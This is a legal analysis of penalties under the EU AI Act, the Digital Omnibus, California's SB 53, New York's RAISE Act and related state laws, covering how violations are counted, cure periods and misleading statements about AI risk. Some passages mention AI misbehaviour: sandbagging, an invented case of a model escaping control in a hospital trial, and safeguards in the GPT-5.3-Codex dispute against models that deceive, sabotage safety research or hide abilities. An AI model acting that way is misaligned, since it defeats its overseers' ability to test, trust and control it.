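The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

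Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), explains that following the code may reduce a fine. The summary doesn't mention a fixed discount, so a provider can't work out in advance how much signing the code would reduce its fine.

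Signing also affects how closely the AI Office examines a company. The Commission will concentrate on checking that signatories follow the code. Other companies have to show how they comply by other means and report the measures they have taken. Skadden (2025), another law firm, notes that they can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This could indirectly increase their risk of fines, because an incomplete answer to any of those requests is itself a breach.

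The Commission can still find that a company has infringed the Act even if the company signed a code of practice and followed it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, confirms that following a code creates no presumption of conformity. But the Commission would struggle to show negligence if the company had followed a code that the Commission had already assessed as adequate.

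A company that signs the code and then ignores it may be worse off for having signed. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments "into account" when it sets a fine, and does not limit this to reducing the fine. The signature also shows that the company knew what the Commission expected, which makes it harder to deny negligence. Meta did not sign the code, so it would at least avoid that problem.

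### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The biggest change in the 2026 amendments concerns who supervises AI systems. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Even when a company uses its own model, national authorities still supervise several sensitive categories, including medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for the police, banks and courts.

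A developer that offers both a model and a chatbot faces two sets of fines from the same institution. If the developer fails to assess the model's systemic risks, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover under Article 101. If the chatbot breaks one of the Act's bans, the AI Office can fine the developer up to 7% under the tiers in Article 99. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, authorities should consider fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. The boundary between model and system will probably cause disputes, because a single failure, such as weak safeguards against misuse, can be described as a fault in either.

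The new *Article 75c*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the AI Office charge a company by the day until it complies, which the Commission cannot do under Article 101. The office can use these periodic penalty payments to make a company answer a formal information request, submit to an inspection, correct a system or keep a binding commitment. The limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read literally, 5% of annual turnover per day would add up to a company's entire annual turnover in 20 days, so the limit presumably refers to turnover averaged over the year. On that reading, a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day. New York and Illinois set the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement at $1,000.

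The Act doesn't make clear whether the Commission can impose daily payments on providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 covers how the Commission sets the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation uses the same phrase in its time limits. But Article 101 grants only the power to fine, and a company would have a strong argument that the Commission can't impose a payment that no provision authorizes. This gap matters most when a provider refuses to let the Commission test a model. The Commission can fine the provider for refusing, but it has no daily charge that grows until the provider complies.

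The Omnibus gave the AI Office several other advantages in cases about systems:

- It can recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that broke the rules.
- It can impose the middle tier of fines for breaches of provisions that Article 99 doesn't list.
- It must publish its non-compliance decisions, with the company's name and any penalty. Article 101 only requires the Commission to inform the board of national representatives about fines on model providers, "as appropriate".

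The limitation period for these cases is five years, but the Omnibus left the Commission to specify what restarts it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes rules under which six investigative steps would restart the period, again with a ten-year limit. The rules were still a draft in mid-October 2026.

The amendments also extended the middle tier of fines to providers that fail to help when another company turns their AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider generally has to supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not make that change.

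The Omnibus kept August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission can start fining model providers. Fines under Article 99 have been possible since August 2, 2025, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). But an authority can fine a company only for breaking a duty that already applies. When legislators postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, they also postponed the fines for breaking them.

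Many existing systems will remain exempt from those fines for even longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the rules. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

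In early December 2026, companies mainly risk fines for AI systems if they use a banned practice or break a transparency duty. Companies whose systems were already generating text, images, audio or video before August 2026 had until December 2 to mark the output in a form that software can detect. A company that missed the deadline can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

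## What counts as one violation, and can it be cured?

A maximum of $1 million per violation limits a developer's total penalty only once a court has decided what counts as one violation. If a developer withholds a required document for 100 days, the state could count one violation or 100, and the maximum would be $1 million or $100 million. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act don't define how to count violations. They also give developers no cure period, meaning time to fix a violation before the state can penalize it. Several other state AI laws define how to count violations, provide a cure period, or do both.

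### Documents, statements, incidents and promises

California penalizes a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", so the natural unit for counting violations is the document. A transparency report that omits three required summaries would count as one violation, not three. A large developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A developer on the three-month schedule that sent none for a year would have committed four violations and could owe up to $4 million.

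The clause refers to a developer that "fails to report an incident", which suggests one violation per incident, however late the report is. An incident that poses an imminent danger to life may count as two violations, because the 24-hour warning and the 15-day report are separate duties.

Statements are harder to count. Suppose a company posts a false claim about a model's risks on its website and repeats it in a press release, and an executive repeats it in an interview. The attorney general could reasonably count three violations, one for each time the company made the claim, but the company would reply that it spread one message.

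A single sentence can also break several rules. For example, a developer might claim in a transparency report that outside experts tested a model, as its framework requires, when nobody did. The claim would be misleading about both how the company manages risk and whether it follows its framework. The report would arguably be non-compliant too, and skipping the test would itself break the framework. That makes up to four violations and $4 million in penalties. The three acts don't rule out counting these violations separately, although a judge might well object to penalizing one lie three times.

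The number of violations is least certain when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A framework contains dozens of commitments and applies to every frontier model the company has. If the company promises a particular test before each release and skips it for three models, it may have committed one violation or three. The penalty clause refers to the framework as a whole, which favors counting one. But then a developer could break a single promise, pay a $1 million penalty and ignore the rest of the framework without further penalty. A court would probably try to avoid that result, most likely by counting each release or each broken commitment.

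Attorneys general would have the most trouble arguing that each day counts as a separate violation. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, so their legislators knew how to write a daily penalty and did not write one for the main violations. In California, the chapter just before SB 53 in the state's business code makes each day a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such clause. Courts often treat such omissions as deliberate. A long delay also makes a violation more severe, and the judge already has to consider severity when setting the amount, so counting days as well would penalize the same delay twice. The state's best reply is that courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That instruction is very general and probably not enough to justify treating a report filed 30 days late as 30 violations.

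Counting each day as a new violation could also affect time limits. SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, and California's default limit for a suit to collect a penalty for the state is one year. If a developer's violation was complete on the day it missed the reporting deadline, an attorney general who learned of the incident 18 months later might be too late. But if each day without a report was a new violation, the state could still sue over the most recent year. A court could also allow the suit by starting the one-year period when the state discovered the violation, or should have.

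The New York office that receives incident reports may be able to settle some of these questions before a judge does. It could use the rulemaking power it has from the New York State Senate to clarify, for example, when a report is so incomplete that it counts as missing. The courts would still have final authority over the penalty clause itself.

### When is a violation "subsequent"?

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for "a first violation" and $3 million "per subsequent violation". The codified clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), defines neither phrase. The enrolled Illinois text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, has almost the same wording and also leaves it undefined.

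Suppose an attorney general proves two violations in one lawsuit, a false statement in March and an unreported incident in May. If "subsequent" just means later, the May violation carries the higher maximum and the developer could owe up to $4 million. If it means committed after a court has penalized an earlier violation, both count as first violations and the developer could owe up to $2 million. With ten violations in one case, the developer could owe up to $28 million under the first reading and $10 million under the second.

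The wording favors the attorney general. Legislators in New York and Illinois wrote "violation", not "judgment" or "finding", and did not require the second violation to be of the same kind as the first. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court similarly held that a "second or subsequent conviction" under a federal gun law could come from the same trial as the first. Congress changed that law in 2018 so that the higher sentence applies only after an earlier conviction has become final. Neither state adopted similar language.

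Developers can argue from the purpose of repeat penalties. Legislators usually raise the penalty for a repeat violation because the first penalty failed to change the company's behavior, and a company that has never been penalized hasn't had the chance to learn from a penalty. Courts also tend to interpret unclear penalty clauses in the defendant's favor. And the chronological reading works badly for simultaneous violations. If a developer publishes a framework that omits a mandatory topic and contains a false statement, neither violation came first. A judge would have to treat both as first violations or pick an order, and picking an order would add $2 million to the maximum penalty for no good reason.

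### How California courts have counted

California courts have counted violations of consumer law for more than 50 years. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and False Advertising Law each allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but neither defines a violation.

The leading case, the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Superior Court* (1973), concerned companies that sold encyclopedias door to door. The attorney general alleged that one of them, Jayhill, used at least 25 misrepresentations in its sales pitch, and wanted to count each as a violation, for a penalty of up to $62,500 per customer approached. The court thought it unreasonable to believe that legislators had intended so large a penalty for a single sales visit. It instead counted one violation for each customer who heard the misrepresentations, which limited the penalty to $2,500 per customer.

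Counting the people affected is harder for newspaper advertisements than for door-to-door sales. In *People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (1979), a California Court of Appeal case, a real estate company had run advertisements exaggerating how fast it sold homes. The trial judge counted each day's edition as one violation of each law, for a maximum of $40,000. Prosecutors wanted to use the newspapers' circulation. The appeal judges calculated that a single advertisement in the Los Angeles Times could then lead to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law, which they considered oppressive enough to be unconstitutional. They ruled instead that each publication is at least one violation, and that the state can add one for every person who read the advertisement or responded to it, such as by making an inquiry.

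Later judges made it easier for the state to prove the number of violations. In a 1993 case about a lawyer who mailed misleading offers to homeowners, the court counted every letter, whether or not anyone opened it. In a 2013 case about a tax preparation company, the court accepted a percentage of the newspapers' circulation and the television audience as the count.

The biggest total came from a case about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant sold by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon. Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, reports that the trial judge found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law in Ethicon's instructions and marketing. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, which came to nearly $344 million.

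Ethicon appealed, asking the court to count days instead, or else to use the rate at which patients needed another operation. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the California Court of Appeal upheld a count based on each deceptive document or communication, because Ethicon had aimed its material at well-defined groups such as the doctors who implant the mesh. The court canceled the penalties for about 33,600 violations involving sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, because the state had shown how Ethicon trained its sales staff but had no evidence of what anyone said in those conversations. The remaining penalty was $302,037,500. The judgment became final in February 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

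Judges can lower the amount for each violation, so a high count does not always produce a high total. In a later case against a private university, summarized by the law firm Severson & Werson, the trial judge set the penalty at $9 per misleading sales call, less than half a percent of the maximum, for a total of $22 million. The appeal court accepted an expert's estimate of the number of calls, based on a fairly small sample, but excluded calls made more than four years before the lawsuit. In such a case, the judge mainly decides what total is reasonable, and the count mostly determines the highest total the judge can set.

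The list of factors for that decision is longer than SB 53's. In *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, the penalty clause of California's False Advertising Law, the list includes the seriousness, persistence and length of the misconduct, whether it was willful, and the defendant's assets and net worth. The UCL has an identical list. The consumer laws therefore let a judge set a higher amount for a rich company.

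If an AI developer publishes a false safety claim on its website, the closest guide is the Olson rule for newspaper advertisements. The state would count one violation for the publication, plus one for each person who read it. Web traffic records should make that easier to estimate than newspaper readership. But the Olson judges wanted the count to relate to what the company gained, or could have gained, from the deception. Counting readers does that better when the claim is in a sales brochure for business customers than when the same claim is in a technical report read by a few hundred researchers, most of whom weren't going to buy anything.

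Counting each reader as a separate violation of SB 53 would produce absurd penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, 400 times the UCL's, so a false claim with 10,000 readers could bring a $10 billion penalty. The court in Jayhill refused to believe that legislators intended a penalty of $62,500 for one customer, and its reasoning is a strong argument against counting readers under SB 53. SB 53 also prohibits making the statement, whether or not anyone hears it. A court would most likely count publications under SB 53 and readers under the UCL. Counting readers could matter in the state's pending UCL case against OpenAI.

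### Other state AI laws

Four other state laws settle some of the questions the frontier acts leave open. The table gives the California and Texas amounts as enacted.

| Law | Amount per violation | How to count | Cure period | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | $5,000 | Each day is a separate violation | None | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
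| Texas TRAIGA | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not | Also $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues | 60 days | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Up to $20,000 | Each consumer or transaction | For curable violations | Attorney general |
| California companion-chatbot law | $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is higher | Not defined | None | Injured individuals |

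California's AI Transparency Act requires companies with popular image, video or audio generators to mark what their systems produce and to offer the public a free tool for detecting it. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2, 2026. A company without a detection tool owes $5,000 a day, or $150,000 for a 30-day month. After 200 days the total reaches $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, and it keeps growing. It is less clear how to count violations for unmarked images. If a company releases a thousand in one day, it could argue that it owes $5,000, and the state could argue for $5 million.

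The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice identifying the violation and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a recurrence.

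If the company does nothing, the penalty depends on whether the court thinks it could have fixed the violation. TRAIGA doesn't define which violations are curable. The penalty for a curable violation is at most $12,000, which a large company could easily ignore. The daily penalty gives it more reason to act, because a violation that continues for 30 days can add between $60,000 and $1.2 million. Under the same clause that covers curable violations, a company that lies to the attorney general about its cure faces the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as one that never tried to fix the violation.

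Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before most of it applied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, adds that the attorney general must write detailed rules before that date and that individuals cannot sue.

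The new law treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. The consumer act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, so an employer that used an automated screening tool on 5,000 job applicants without giving them the required notices could face up to $100 million in penalties. The law also allows violations to be cured where possible, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

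California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is higher. A teenager who should have received one reminder a day for a year but got none could claim $365,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, but the minimum claim is $1,000 if the whole year counts as one. Enforcement through these suits doesn't depend on an attorney general's priorities, but it does require an injury, and most violations of the frontier acts injure nobody.

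### One false statement and one late report

An invented example shows how large the differences are. In spring 2027, a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion announces on its website that its new model gave no useful help with biological weapons in tests, although the test results show that it did. Two months later, the company loses control of the model during a hospital trial, and several patients are injured before staff shut it down. The company reports the incident to California and New York 30 days after each state's deadline. By the time it understands what happened, the danger has passed, so the 24-hour deadline does not apply.

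On the narrow count, the company has committed two violations, one for the statement and one for the incident. On the broad count, each of the 30 days is a separate violation. Under the UCL, the broad count also adds one violation for each of the 100,000 Californians who read the false statement.

| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $2 million | $31 million |
| RAISE Act, if "subsequent" means after an earlier penalty | $2 million | $31 million |
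| RAISE Act, if "subsequent" means later in time | $4 million | $91 million |
| UCL | $5,000 | About $250 million |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €600 million |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the narrow count is much more likely for the reasons given above, so the realistic maximum is $2 million in California and $2 million to $4 million in New York. Each state could seek its own penalty. If the company had sent both states the same report on the same day, the report would have been 12 days more overdue in New York, because the deadline there is shorter.

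The UCL total depends almost entirely on the number of readers. Days of delay add only $75,000, while 100,000 readers add $250 million. If the court decided that the announcement was also advertising, the state could add the same sum again under the False Advertising Law, as it did in the pelvic mesh case. A judge is unlikely to award anything near that for one web page, but even $50 per reader would come to $5 million, more than SB 53 allows for both violations together on the narrow count. All of this assumes that the state can use the UCL for violations of SB 53, which a developer would certainly contest, although a false statement can violate the UCL independently of SB 53.

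Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for this company is €600 million, no matter how long the delay lasts or how many people read the false announcement. The fine would be for the late report. The false announcement is not a breach listed in Article 101, although repeating it in reply to a formal request from the Commission would be. The number of violations could still matter if a provider committed two unrelated breaches. In EU competition law, separate infringements can each carry a fine up to the maximum, and the Commission might try the same approach under the AI Act.

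### Should a company get time to fix a violation?

The case for a cure period is that these laws aim at compliance. A company that receives a notice and publishes a missing document within 60 days has given the public what the law requires, while a lawsuit over the same document could take years. A cure period matters most when the duties are new and nobody knows exactly what they require. A developer may honestly believe that a two-page summary of its testing is enough. The attorney general could correct that mistake with a notice and a deadline, at little cost to either side, and save the office's few specialists for serious cases.

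California's consumer privacy law, which originally gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after notice, provides some evidence on cure periods. In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, the state's attorney general reported that 75% of the companies that received a notice had acted to comply within that time. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. That is a good result, but it covers only companies the state had caught and doesn't measure how many others had delayed complying because they knew that a first notice would cost them nothing. California voters had already decided to end the automatic cure period, which ended in 2023.

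The main objection to cure periods is that incentive to wait. If a company can always fix a violation after receiving notice, it loses nothing by ignoring the law until then. The problem is worse when violations are hard to detect, as in AI safety, where outsiders will rarely notice that a developer has skipped a test or kept an incident quiet. A penalty also has to deter companies that are never caught, but a cure period removes it even for companies that are caught and then fix the violation.

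Many violations of the frontier acts are also impossible to undo. A developer can file a late incident report, but the agency needed it in time to alert hospitals or other developers. The developer can correct a false statement after customers have relied on it, or run a skipped safety test on a model that millions of people are already using. These steps achieve compliance on paper, but the public has already lost the protection the rule was meant to provide. A right to cure would also lead to litigation over which violations are curable, as is likely in Texas.

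The frontier acts leave room for leniency without a formal cure period. A developer that learns more about an incident after its first report can file an amended one, and good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time aren't violations. In New York and Illinois, the $1,000 daily penalty for false information in a disclosure statement stops growing when the developer corrects the information. An attorney general can send a warning letter before suing, and a judge can find a violation less severe because the developer corrected it promptly. The EU's informal compliance dialogues also leave room for leniency. But none of these laws gives a developer the right to escape a penalty by fixing the problem.

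A narrower cure period could keep most of the benefit. It might cover faults that outsiders can see and a correction can almost fully repair, such as a missing web address or an omitted section in a published document. It would exclude incident reports, false statements and failures to follow a safety framework. It would apply only once, so that a company could not routinely use it to extend the deadline.

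## When is a misleading statement about AI risk punishable?

California, New York and Illinois ban the same misleading statements in almost the same words. To win a penalty, an attorney general must prove that a large frontier developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its own framework. The developer has a defense if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The EU's AI Act instead penalizes companies for misleading the regulator.

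### What the attorney general has to prove

A chief executive's post about a new model should count as the company's statement, because a company makes statements through the people who speak for it as well as through its website and published documents. The executive wouldn't owe the penalty, because the three acts penalize only the developer. But general deception laws can apply to individuals. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the attorney general accuses them of launching ChatGPT with deceptive practices and disregarding safety warnings.

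Many false claims about AI safety fall outside the ban because the acts define catastrophic risk narrowly. A developer could lie about how often its chatbot encourages self-harm without violating any of the three acts, since that danger doesn't involve more than 50 casualties in a single incident. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer that understated how much information about dangerous chemistry its model could provide might argue that textbooks contain the same material. The ban does cover statements that exaggerate a catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. For example, a company would violate it by falsely claiming, perhaps to impress investors, that its model could shut down a power grid unaided.

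None of the acts defines "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and in consumer law a claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy. The frontier acts don't specify an equivalent audience. A court would probably ask whether the truth would have mattered to the officials and members of the public for whom developers publish these documents. It should matter to them if a developer invented an outside evaluation, but not if it got the number of test questions slightly wrong.

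The acts don't limit the audience either, so a false claim can violate them whether the developer makes it to a journalist, a customer or a state agency. New York's original version banned false or misleading statements only if the developer made them "knowingly" and in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The March 2026 rewrite removed both limits, although it weakened the law in most other respects.

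The rewrite also dropped the original's express ban on misleading omissions. A developer that doesn't mention a failed test has made no statement, although its transparency report may be incomplete, which is a separate violation. But if it announces that the model passed four tests and omits that it failed a fifth, the announcement is misleading even though every word is true. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for securities fraud in 2024, holding that silence alone is not a misleading statement.

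### Honest mistakes

The good-faith exception protects a developer only if its statement was both honest and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, and the claim turns out to be wrong. If the company tested the model carefully and believed the results, it owes no penalty. This should hold even if the model deliberately underperformed in the tests, a behavior called sandbagging. If managers believed the claim but never read the test results that contradicted it, they were honest but not reasonable, so the company can owe a penalty. It can also owe one if its published evidence looks convincing but its managers know that a later test went badly.

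In effect, the acts punish carelessness as well as lying. California's ban was originally stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Without it, a careful developer could have owed a penalty for a scientific error. That would have been a poor rule because tests in this field are often unreliable, so developers would have been safest publishing as little as possible.

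SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith. Courts normally expect the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies. Putting that burden on the company would help the state considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about what its managers knew.

The exception concerns the time when the developer made the statement. If a company learns in June that a claim it published in March was wrong, none of the acts expressly requires it to correct the claim. An attorney general could argue that leaving the claim on the company's website repeats it in bad faith, but a court might not agree. The rule for disclosure statements is stricter. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a daily penalty for uncorrected false information, with no exception for honest mistakes.

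The Illinois General Assembly delayed only the framework duty, not the ban on misleading statements, so a developer that broke its framework in 2027 might escape a penalty for the breach but still owe one for claiming it had complied. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify.

### Misleading the European Commission

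Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because incomplete information is enough, the Commission doesn't have to show that an omission made the rest of an answer misleading. It must still show intent or negligence, so a careful and honest company should avoid a fine, much as it would in the United States.

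Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for misleading information is 3% of turnover if the information concerns a general-purpose model and 1% if it concerns an AI system. This is because Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading answers, while Article 101 has a single maximum for all violations. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €100 million for a misleading answer about a hiring tool and up to €300 million for one about a general-purpose model.

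A practical case for the higher maximum is that regulators can't learn how a company trained a model, or what happened in its internal tests, just by using the model. They can learn a lot about a hiring tool, by contrast, by running it on sample applications. The maximum would be 1% if OpenAI misled the AI Office about ChatGPT and 3% if it misled the office about the model inside ChatGPT. In a dispute, OpenAI would therefore have good reason to argue that the office had asked about the chatbot.

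Article 101 is less clear about information that a provider volunteers. The clause mentions formal requests and then misleading information, without saying that the information must be a reply to a request. Read alone, the words on misleading information would cover a false claim in an informal compliance dialogue, where the Commission hopes to settle most problems. A court might limit them to replies to formal requests because the same clause mentions both. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by putting its most important questions in a formal request.

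### Older laws on deception

A false claim about AI risk can also violate advertising and securities laws. These laws cover many more subjects than the frontier acts, but each protects a particular audience.

| Law | Subject of the statement | Audience | Is an honest mistake a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois Act | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Anyone | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
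| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Anything the Commission needs to supervise a model | The Commission | Yes, unless the provider was negligent |
| California's UCL | Any business matter | The public | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Anything likely to affect consumers' choices | Consumers | No |
| Securities fraud rule (Rule 10b-5) | Anything important to investors | Investors | Yes, unless the company was reckless |
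| Securities Act, Section 11 | Contents of the registration statement for a share offering | Buyers of the shares | Not for the company |

California's UCL bans "fraudulent" business practices, which courts interpret as those likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. The law applies to developers of every size and covers statements about ordinary dangers, such as those to teenagers. The state's pending case against OpenAI includes deception claims. The UCL is less useful when a company lies only to a government agency, because the lie doesn't reach customers.

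New York also recently strengthened its general law. The New York Insurance Association's legislative newsletter, *Bills on the Move* (2026), lists two measures the governor had just signed: the RAISE Act amendments and an expansion of the attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices, and it doesn't need to prove intent. However, it usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. A first offender normally receives an order to stop and faces penalties if it disobeys. Under SB 53, California can seek a civil penalty for a single false claim, which the FTC generally can't do.

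Securities law can be much more expensive for a company than any of these. Under Rule 10b-5, investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over a material misstatement connected with buying or selling securities, if the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. After Alphabet discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, it told investors in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue, because a warning that something might go wrong can mislead people if it has already gone wrong. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A listed AI developer would face the same argument if it warned investors that its models "could" escape its control after one already had.

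The standard is even stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement describing its business and risks, and Section 11 of the Securities Act makes it liable to buyers for material false statements there, even if it was honest and careful. A false claim about a model's dangers could therefore be exempt under SB 53 but still lead to damages for shareholders. Because of this liability, companies list every risk they can think of in these documents. State attorneys general can use these lists, because a developer can't easily defend a reassuring safety report after warning investors about the same danger. But investors can recover only for financial losses, so securities law offers them little if a lie about biological weapons never affects the share price.

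### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Altman calling the model OpenAI's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

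The dispute is about what the framework requires at that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the framework's safeguards against misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. These safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk that a misaligned model escapes human control, according to the standard quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes them as protection against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

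OpenAI replied that the model didn't need the extra safeguards because, in its interpretation, they apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed out that it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, and a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

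Critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

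The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks" and that met OpenAI's threshold in a test of complete cyberattacks on a simulated network. Neither proves that the model could work alone for the much longer periods OpenAI may have had in mind. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test, relied on indirect ones and decided that the safeguards were unnecessary, although the same caution would have favored adding them.

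California's attorney general could bring two claims on these facts. The first is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so the court would have to decide what the framework meant. If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI violated SB 53 even if it honestly misread its own document. The second claim is that OpenAI made a misleading statement when it told the public that it had complied. OpenAI could defeat this claim even if it lost the first, because it would need only an honest and reasonable interpretation of the framework. If the framework is really ambiguous, OpenAI probably had one.

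OpenAI has another problem if the clarification in the safety report added a condition that the framework didn't contain, because it then looks like a material modification. The California Legislature didn't specify whether such a change takes effect before the company publishes it. Developers have 30 days to publish a change, so one could claim that it relaxed a rule the day before a release and reveal the change four weeks later. Judges should be reluctant to accept that claim, because the public would spend those four weeks reading a promise that the company had already abandoned.

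The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it had not announced an SB 53 case over the release, and no court had interpreted the disputed text.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

If a company risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise but not a vague one, its lawyers will recommend vague promises. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project shows that this objection is serious, because the company's best defense was that its own framework was unclear.

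A company can still be liable for an ambiguous statement. Under the FTC's policy on deception, if reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A California court could similarly hold ambiguity in a framework against the developer that wrote it, which would give companies a strong reason to write clearly.

Developers face less legal risk from empty promises than from ambiguous ones. Courts generally dismiss statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead anyone. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive was violating, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations. A frontier AI framework should be harder to dismiss this way, because the acts require developers to comply with it. But even a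 binding promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is hard to break if the company decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leaders approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, so overruling the advisers doesn't in itself violate the framework.

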